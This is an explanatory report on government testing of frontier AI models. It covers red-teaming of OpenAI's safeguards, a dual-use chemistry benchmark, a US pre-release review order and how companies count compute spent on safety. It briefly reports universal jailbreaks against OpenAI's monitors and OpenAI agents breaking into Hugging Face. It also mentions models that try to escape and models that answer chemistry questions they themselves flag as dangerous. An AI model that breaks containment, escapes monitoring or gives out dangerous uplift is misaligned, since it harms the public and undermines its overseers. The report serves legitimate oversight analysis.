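The quick repair is weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats unwelcome findings. Customers would leave a service that let strangers into their accounts, and OpenAI fixed the flaws without giving up a launch and probably without losing revenue. A finding that a popular product should come off the market would be a much harder test of the relationship.

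### OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse

The UK institute's work with OpenAI lasted longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, but was not tied to either launch. The institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. Their staff met about once a week.

The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed reports on the weaknesses it found. Depending on the problem, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained the classifiers further. Some configuration flaws let harmful material in or out of the product without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would probably have missed these flaws because they came from how the product's parts fitted together. OpenAI also used the universal jailbreaks that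 the institute had found against its monitors to measure whether the monitors improved.

By the end, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. On the ordinary service, OpenAI would probably have noticed those warnings and eventually banned the account. Part of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI monitoring its users and acting on what it finds, and an attacker who could keep opening new accounts would get more chances. According to OpenAI, the institute thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger.

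The UK AI Security Institute's own account, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is far shorter. It confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute's staff in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. The figures and descriptions of repairs come from those posts, which both companies published on September 12, 2025. The institute endorsed the posts, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But each company chose which findings to describe, and it would be unlikely to include a flaw that it had decided not to fix.

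### Who may publish the findings

A tester has a good reason to keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it. The reason is much weaker afterward, and the September 2025 posts show that a company can describe a flaw in general terms without helping anyone exploit it.

The known agreements don't guarantee that results will be published. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind has no clause on who must approve a publication. NIST mentioned sharing information and giving the government a clear understanding of what AI can do when it announced the US agreements of May 2026, but it didn't promise to inform the public. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US center had since stopped publishing its research. The companies therefore decide how much the public hears about the center's tests of their models.

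### Google DeepMind and the UK institute

Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, reported that the company's memorandum with Britain focused on science and clean energy. The memorandum also covers safety and the use of AI in schools and public services. The safety part extends a relationship that began in November 2023, when the institute started testing the company's most capable models.

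The new work is research, and its products will be papers more often than repairs. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, name three subjects:

- how to monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble
- "socioaffective misalignment", which occurs when a model follows its instructions correctly but still harms the well-being of the person using it
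- how AI might affect the economy, which the partners will study by simulating real work tasks and having experts score them

The UK AI Security Institute's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, lists only monitoring and the economy among the initial research subjects. Both sides promise to publish jointly and share access to data and ideas.

Such research could be more useful than a list of flaws in one product. A better way to monitor reasoning would help every developer, while a patch to Gemini, Google's chatbot, helps only Google and its customers. But it's harder for outsiders to tell whether a research partnership is working. With the ChatGPT Agent flaws, they can ask when OpenAI received the report and when it fixed them. A research partnership has no such dates, so its output could decline for a year before anyone outside noticed.

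The institute also has to test Google DeepMind's models while writing papers with the company's researchers and depending on it for access. These ties make it more awkward for the institute to criticize the company, though they don't show that it has softened a finding.

### Microsoft's agreements with both agencies

Microsoft announced agreements with the US center and the UK institute in May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes tests of the company's frontier models and work on the tests themselves. Microsoft will develop more systematic ways of attacking models with the US center, including shared datasets and procedures others can repeat. It will study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them with the UK institute. A further project is on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

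Repeatability is a serious problem in red-teaming. If one team breaks a model in six hours and another team fails to break a different model in a week, the difference may come from the models or from the teams. With shared procedures, an agency could compare one company's model with another's, or this year's models with last year's.

The drawback is that Microsoft will know a good deal about tests that may be used on its own models. Its engineers could train a model to pass them, perhaps without meaning to. An agency can limit this problem by writing some of the questions itself and keeping them from the company.

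### Scale's chemistry benchmark

Scale and the US center have produced a test of this guarded kind called DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. Scale keeps the data private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. The two organizations announced their CRADA in February 2025, and Scale published the benchmark on October 28, 2026. Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

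DualChem's questions are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge could help a legitimate chemist or someone trying to make a dangerous substance. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. The questions in DualChem cover subjects such as designing and synthesizing molecules. Experts selected them, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. On average, they answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. More worrying, the models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers found no tendency for the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

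The scores are difficult to translate into a level of danger. DualChem is concerned with uplift, the extra help a model gives a beginner beyond what the person already knows. A correct answer is only part of that, because the beginner still has to understand it, get the materials and do the work. A wrong answer could set the person back.

Scale and the center took about 20 months to get from agreement to benchmark, during which the leading developers released several generations of models. The questions can be reused on newer models, so later tests may give a better return on the effort. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could repeat the process in any field the government cares about, and that it is up to the government to analyze the results and make policy decisions.

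### Is there a joint team?

None of the documents on these partnerships describes a team formally staffed by both a company and an agency. Isaac and Larter write of "combining our teams' expertise", and the UK institute promises "dedicated work between our teams", both of which imply separate teams. Madhu Sehwag, who led the DualChem research at Scale, worked alongside the US center's staff but was part of the company. The TRAINS Taskforce does bring together people from different organizations, but all of them are government bodies.

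In practice, a "joint team" is two groups with separate employers working on the same problem. They meet, share data and sometimes write papers together, but each group answers to its own managers.

Keeping the two staffs separate helps protect the government's testers. OpenAI can fire its own liaison staff, as it did in the autumn of 2026, but it cannot fire someone at the UK institute, though it can give the institute less access next time. A team with a single leader and shared staff might work faster, but the two sides would have to agree on who appoints the leader, which secrets each member may see and who can remove a member whose findings are unwelcome.

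The White House Accord does not change this, because the internal teams its signatories agreed to form will belong to the companies. They agreed on December 3, 2026 to form the teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### The June 2026 order

Trump's June order created a further route to government testing and gave the leading role to security officials. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run it. The Commerce Department, which has the agreements with developers, is only among those they consult. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a review would go as follows:

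1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with other officials, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities and a classified threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

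The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to chosen organizations, and the public may have to wait longer. The government must accept suitable terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Every step is voluntary for the developer, although, according to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

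The threshold depends only on hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping people make a biological weapon would fall outside the definition, although the US center could still test it under its own agreements. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside check on either decision. A company that disagreed could decline to take part, but it would have trouble disputing a threshold it might not be allowed to see.

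### The framework nobody outside has read

The order gave officials 60 days to write the framework for these reviews. An unnamed White House official told reporters on August 3 that they had met the deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft by then, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, wrote that the tests assess how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Forlini (2026) reported a day later that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and that several companies had traveled to Washington to go over the current draft.

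The official had conceded that the framework was unclassified, but added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark appears in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit on September 1. The nonprofit had asked for the framework's text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on.

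On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished when Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) appeared on November 6, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

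The government had to list the records it was withholding. One is a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government invoked the national security exemption, among other grounds, and warned of "grave damage" from disclosure. That is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified, unless the government has since classified it.

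Another 28 of the records are messages sent to AI companies from June 25 to September 17, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government was therefore approving partners more than a month before it finished its framework. At least one developer has gone through a review since then. OpenAI's Altman said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". But CBS News pointed out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say that they took part, so outsiders cannot tell how many models the government has reviewed, or whether any developer changed a model because of what the reviewers found.

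It is also unclear how free a company is to refuse a voluntary review. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models came ten days after Trump signed the order. According to Protect Democracy, the controls led to a worldwide suspension of public access to both models within 90 minutes, and when Anthropic restored Mythos, only government-approved partners could use it at first. The controls were legally separate from the voluntary reviews, but any developer deciding whether to volunteer would remember what happened.

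American reviews can also interfere with British ones. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarized in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

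## How a share of compute is promised and measured

A government agency can see for itself whether a company handed over a model on time. With a compute pledge, outsiders may have trouble even working out how much the company promised. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20%, the best-known pledge of this kind, has readings that differ by a factor of 15. A share of compute only becomes a definite amount once the company has settled five things:

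1. the unit it counts in
2. the total that the share is a share of
3. the period in which it will use the compute
4. what counts as safety work
5. who may reassign capacity that the safety team is not using

### What each part changes

The unit used to measure promised compute matters because large developers use several generations of chips from several makers, and an hour on an old chip does less work than an hour on a new one. If a new chip does three times the work of an old one, a company that promised its safety team 300 chip-hours could supply them all on old chips, and the team would get only as much computing as 100 hours on new ones. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly publish how they use their compute. Companies would convert all chip-hours into those of one standard chip and publish the conversion ratios.

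The total from which a company promises a share could be every chip it has, only the chips in use, or only the chips that do research. The date also matters, because a fifth of the chips a company has today becomes a smaller share of the total as the company buys more. Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* puts the growth of the world's AI chip capacity at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster, according to the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

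If a pledge has a four-year deadline and no yearly minimum, the company can wait until the final months to use nearly all of the promised compute. It can also choose how broadly to define safety work. A narrow definition covers research on keeping models under control. A broad one might add red-teaming, filters that catch misuse by customers, monitoring of the company's own agents, and even computer security.

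The fifth part is easy to overlook. A safety team's need for chips varies from day to day, and leaving them idle between experiments would be wasteful, so someone lends them to another team and decides when the safety team gets them back.

OpenAI has published figures that show how quickly it reassigned chips after restricting a model for safety reasons. In August 2026 it moved its Astra model into more secure environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. A pledge of compute for safety would need a rule about freed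 capacity if the safety team is to get any of it.

### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made its promise on July 5, 2023, when it announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

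The plan needed a lot of compute. The team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast number of chips so that it could do most of the remaining work. Before relying on it, the researchers would have to train it and search it for bad behavior. They also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether their methods caught the misalignment. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

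OpenAI's announcement included a purpose, superintelligence alignment, and a period of four years, but no unit, yearly schedule or rule about unused capacity. The total was also unclear, because "secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using or could also include chips it had ordered for later.

News outlets often simplified the wording further. The South China Morning Post wrote of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could be read as including future purchases. Quartz later described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, without giving a date. Both versions make the pledge sound much more generous than a share of what the company had in July 2023.

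### The refused requests

Less than a year later, half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 compute. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and allocated the team far less than that share. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

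One source said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% each year for four years, or 5% a year for four years. It might also have meant 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The team still produced some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But a source told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

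Office politics seems to have made the shortage worse. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work. Five of the sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after that, although another said it had had trouble from the beginning. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. The four-year promise was weak because one person's falling-out with the chief executive was enough to undermine it.

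Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe.

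Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to questions for the article. Still, Leike led the team and described the shortage under his own name, so there is little reason to doubt it. How much compute the team received is less certain. An 18-month New Yorker investigation later put it at 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

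### How much was 20%?

An example shows how much the missing details mattered. Suppose OpenAI had enough compute in July 2023 for 100 units of work a year, and that this amount doubled every year. Over four years, its compute would be enough for 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in total.

| Meaning of "20%" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years | Share of the 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
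| A fifth of each year's compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the 300 units in the first row, though a reader who heard "20% of OpenAI's compute" would probably expect that amount. The second row arguably fits the announcement best, because a company that dedicates a fifth of its chips to a project for four years would normally keep them running throughout. But OpenAI could also defend the last two rows, in which it owes 20 units in total.

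On that reading, the promise required little of OpenAI's compute. In the fourth year, OpenAI would use 20 units about every nine days, so it could ignore the pledge for almost the entire period and still keep it by devoting about nine days of computing to it at the end.

Doubling each year is also a cautious assumption. If OpenAI's compute grew 3.3 times a year, like the world's AI chips, 20 units every year would be about 1.6% of the four-year total, and 20 units in all would be 0.4%.

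The table also shows why the reported 1–2% is hard to judge. That share in the first year fell far short if OpenAI owed the team 20 units that year, but it was on schedule if OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the fourth year. However, OpenAI disbanded the team before the fourth year, so the team could not have received the rest.

### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it was still upholding the commitment, and said it had always been for safety efforts "happening across our company, not just to a specific team". Altman posted the same thing.

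The 2023 announcement partly supports this. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected many other teams to contribute, so compute that went to another team's work on superintelligence could fairly count.

OpenAI's reply also described the purpose as "AI safety", which is much broader than superintelligence alignment. In 2023, OpenAI had said the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. If those efforts count toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it was already doing. The reply also replaced "four years" with "a multi-year period", which has no deadline.

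The senators had asked about 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. OpenAI answered that it had promised 20% of the resources it "had secured", and did not say how much less that might be.

Under the original wording, OpenAI has until July 2027 to use the compute, so nobody can yet show that it literally broke the pledge. But it announced the team and the 20% in the same sentence, and Leike publicly celebrated the number, so the team had good reason to expect most of that compute. OpenAI denied the team the chips and then relied on a reading of the pledge that few people outside the company would have guessed in 2023.

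### Anthropic's 6%

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published a measured share of compute, reporting what it had already used without promising a minimum. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the allocation of compute, the amount of research done by AI, and the oversight of AI agents.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. The safety category included alignment, evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

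A lot of research improves both safety and performance. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted work that advanced the two equally as capability work, and therefore called the 6% figure conservative. This rule is sensible for a company reporting on itself, since a looser one would have made it look better.

The company also said that about 12% of the research and development compute directed by AI agents went to safety. Since safety received 6% of all research and development compute, it must have received less than 6% of the compute that AI agents did not direct. Large training runs may explain the gap if people still direct most of them, because these runs use enormous amounts of compute and count as capability work.

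Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring". The figure was a share of research compute, not of all compute. The phrase "safety monitoring" also leaves out research on how to make models safe, which the category included.

A single week is a short sample. If a large training run had started or finished a few days earlier, the share might have been quite different with no change in Anthropic's safety work. The company says it will publish its measurements regularly, which should help. The July figure also predates the staff moves Amodei announced in November, so later reports may show whether compute shifted along with staff.

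### OpenAI's 2026 figures

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources toward safety in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company reportedly told MIT Technology Review that it had moved 5–10% of its compute to safety.

Anthropic's 6% is the share of compute that safety had in a particular week, while OpenAI's figure is a change in that share. A company that moves 5% of its compute to safety could go from 1% to 6%, or from 15% to 20%. Without OpenAI's starting point, nobody can tell which company gives safety the larger share.

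The two companies' percentages may also be of different totals. Anthropic's is a percentage of research and development compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. If OpenAI meant 5–10% of all its compute, the same amount would be a larger percentage of its research compute. Unless OpenAI follows Anthropic's rule for work that serves both safety and capability, one company may count a project as safety that the other would count as capability.

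An invented example from Dean and Larsen makes it possible to see how much these choices matter. Their imaginary company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research (mostly safety), and 4% for filters that check for misuse. Another 7% is idle, and the rest serves customers. This company could truthfully report any of the following:

| What the company counts as safety | What it counts as the total | Safety's share |
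|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Safety research and misuse filters | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and misuse filters | Compute in use | 8.6% |

The highest figure is more than double the lowest, although the chips are doing exactly the same work in every row.

The extra 20% that OpenAI's monitoring adds to the work it covers is unrelated to the 20% in the 2023 pledge, though the two are easy to confuse. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* has a headline about companies dedicating 20% of their resources to alignment, but correctly states that OpenAI is not using 20% of its chips, budget or researchers for this.

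If OpenAI monitors work that takes 30 of every 100 units of its compute, the monitoring adds 6 units, or 5.7% of the new total of 106. The true percentage depends on how much of OpenAI's work the system covers. In August, it covered reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, along with all use of Astra.

### Work with two purposes

A company can also raise its safety share without reallocating any compute, by relabeling research that improves both safety and capability. Suppose 6% of its research compute goes to work that improves only safety, 70% to work that improves only capability, and 24% to work that improves both. Under a strict rule like Anthropic's, the safety share is 6%. It rises to 18% if the company counts half of the mixed work as safety, and to 30% if it counts all of it.

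This is more than a minor problem because a lot of important alignment research is mixed. Training models on human feedback is one of the main ways to make them behave well, and it also makes them more pleasant and useful to customers. The Superalignment team's central goal, an AI system that can do alignment research as well as a person, is an even better example. Such a system could probably do other AI research too, and OpenAI could use it to build stronger models faster. Under strict accounting, much of the team's work might have counted as capability research.

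Dean and Larsen are stricter than Anthropic, counting any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They want companies to be able to slow AI development by using less compute for capability research, and a looser rule would let a company continue that research under another name. To discourage this, they would have companies publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects not classified as capability research.

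In a related proposal, *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that any definition will misclassify some projects. They would rather count a safety project as capability than a capability project as safety. They say the safest definition is also the simplest, which is to count everything an AI company does as capability. But the company could then get no credit for safety research, so they propose a narrower definition.

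A strict definition of safety work has a drawback when the target is a minimum share for safety. Some of the most useful safety research also makes models better at following instructions or explaining their reasoning, which customers want. If none of this mixed work counted, a company trying to reach 20% would have a reason to prefer projects with no commercial value, even when the mixed projects did more to reduce risk. Reporting mixed work separately would avoid much of this problem and let readers calculate the safety share with and without it.

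### Is a share of compute worth measuring?

Compute is easier to verify than vaguer signs of commitment. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Because outside auditors could compare a company's logs with the chips it has, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to publish audited reports of how they allocate their compute.

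Published research is much easier for outsiders to count, but it gives a distorted picture of how much of a company's research is on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to classify what the companies publish. One commenter objected that the companies keep most of their work on improving language models secret, so safety will look like a larger share of their research than it is. Google DeepMind's safety share looks smaller because it also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its chatbots.

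A share of compute can also mislead because safety research often needs fewer chips than training a frontier model, a point Anthropic makes about its own 6%. In one of its experiments, nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem and closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents used roughly $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was spending about that much on AI agents every month, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A very good safety project can therefore use too little compute to show up in a company's percentages.

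The share can also change for reasons unrelated to the amount of safety work. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for capability, then halts a big training run that used 50 of the capability units. Safety's share rises from 6% to 12%, although the safety team's work hasn't changed. The pause may well make the world safer, but it is better measured by the fall in capability compute than by the rise in safety's share. A company could also double its safety compute and still report a falling share if it tripled all other compute.

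Accidents can also raise the share of compute used for safety. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The investigation counts as safety work, but a company with better containment would not have needed it. Similarly, a company whose models try to escape more often than another's will probably need more compute to monitor them, and its higher share would indicate a problem.

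The amount of compute still matters. The Superalignment team had ideas it could not test because it lacked chips, and a share close to zero should worry anyone who hears that safety is a priority. Above some minimum, though, outsiders can learn little from a rise from 6% to 8% unless the company also reports the number of chip-hours and what the teams did with them.

It would be more useful to know how much compute a team in Superalignment's position asked for, how much it got and how long it waited. A safety team that uses 3% of the chips and gets everything it requests may be better off than one that uses 10% and cannot run its most important experiments. These numbers are also imperfect, since a team may stop asking after enough refusals. But OpenAI's executives must have known them fairly well in 2023 and 2024, because they were turning down the requests.

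## How much compute government testing needs and who supplies it

OpenAI's safety researchers had to ask their own executives for chips. A government tester usually has to ask the company it is testing, because most leading developers keep the weights of their best models private and run the models on computers they own or rent. A broad test of what a model can do may take a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, but showing that a model almost never does something dangerous can take millions.

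### Why a test uses so much

Companies generally charge for their models by the token. An AI agent trying to break into a network may work for hours, using tokens at every step as it runs commands, reads the results and changes its plan. The UK institute (AISI) found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that would take a person one minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's.

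Testers also need many tasks, since a model may be good at one kind of attack and bad at another. They need several attempts at each, because a model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs of each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. That is 535 runs and at most about 27 billion tokens.

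At about $10 each, 535 runs would cost about $5,350. That was the average cost per run when AISI tested models on some of its hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, in an earlier study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The most expensive run cost less than $60. The estimate is only a rough guide because the study used a different set of tasks and models released up to November 2025.

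### What a token limit hides

Testers save money by limiting how many tokens a model may use on each attempt. A model that reaches the limit fails the attempt, and testers can't tell from the score whether the task was too hard or the model needed more tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks to find out how much the limits matter. Most of the researchers work at the UK institute. For the five benchmarks that don't involve hacking, they used six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in only five of them did the researchers tell it whether its answers were right. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and it summarized its earlier work when it ran short of memory.

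| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
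| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

More compute doesn't help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual limits were already high. AISI's shorter account gives a gain of about 25% for these two, but it measures from 1 million tokens rather than from the usual limits. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

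Hacking matters most to the agencies, and token limits hid much of what models could do there. Ten models attempted 71 short hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit, and the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

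The newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so a tester who keeps the same token limit every year will miss more of what the models can do each year and underestimate how fast they are improving. AISI found that the improvement trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

One objection is that the researchers made the tasks easier by telling the models when they had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The feedback is fairly realistic for the hacking exercises, though, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work.

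### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 the UK institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network has separate corporate, management and research systems. Earlier tests of this kind had a deliberately planted way in, and this one had none. A model starts on a machine connected to the network, with no password, and has to get administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports these medians for OpenAI's two newest models:

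| Model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

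A mistake in the network's setup made the test easier than the institute intended, because the models could reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models could break into a well-defended company, but good evidence of a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not complete the test.

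GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, using a median of 73.1 million tokens. Under the earlier study's limit of 50 million tokens, at least half of those runs would have failed, and the model would have looked unreliable.

If the average cost was close to the median, the 12 runs used about $2,000 of compute. The institute spent five months building the network, so its staff almost certainly cost far more than the compute. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes the institute as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The models might have done more with more compute, but the institute would first have needed a harder test.

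### Ruling out a rare failure

One successful run is enough to show that a model can break into a network, but it takes many more to show that a model rarely does something dangerous. A failure rate that seems tiny in a laboratory can still mean many failures in practice. If customers give an agent a million jobs a day and it does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000, that is 100 dangerous acts a day.

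If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 29,956 runs. So after about 30,000 runs without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The table applies GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy to several failure rates.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no failure | Cost at $168 a run |
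|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $503,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $5.0 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $50.3 million |

Five million dollars is about half of the US center's annual budget. At 15.4 hours per run, the center would also need enough compute for about 640 simultaneous runs around the clock to finish in the 30 days that Trump's June order allows.

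The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Each run is independent and has the same chance of failure.
- The testers notice every failure.
- The average run costs about as much as the median one.
- No failure occurs. If one does, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in all to reach the same conclusion, at a cost of about $8 million.
- The model behaves in the test as it would in real use.

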